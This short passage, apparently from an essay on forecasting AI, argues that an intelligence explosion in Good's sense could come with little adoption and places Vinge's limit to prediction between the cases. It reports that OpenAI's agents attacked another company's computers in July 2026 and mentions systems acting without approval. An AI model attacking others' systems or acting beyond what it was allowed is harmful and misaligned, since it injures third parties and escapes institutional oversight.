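An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could happen with almost no adoption, so the share of shops using AI would help little in predicting its date.

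Vinge's limit to prediction lies between these cases. A few systems with very unusual abilities might make the future hard to foresee before many people used them, particularly if they affected people who had never chosen to adopt them. OpenAI's agents affected such people on a small scale in July 2026, when they attacked another company's computers. Institutions can slow the use of AI in a hospital by withholding approval, but this does not protect them from a system that acts without approval.
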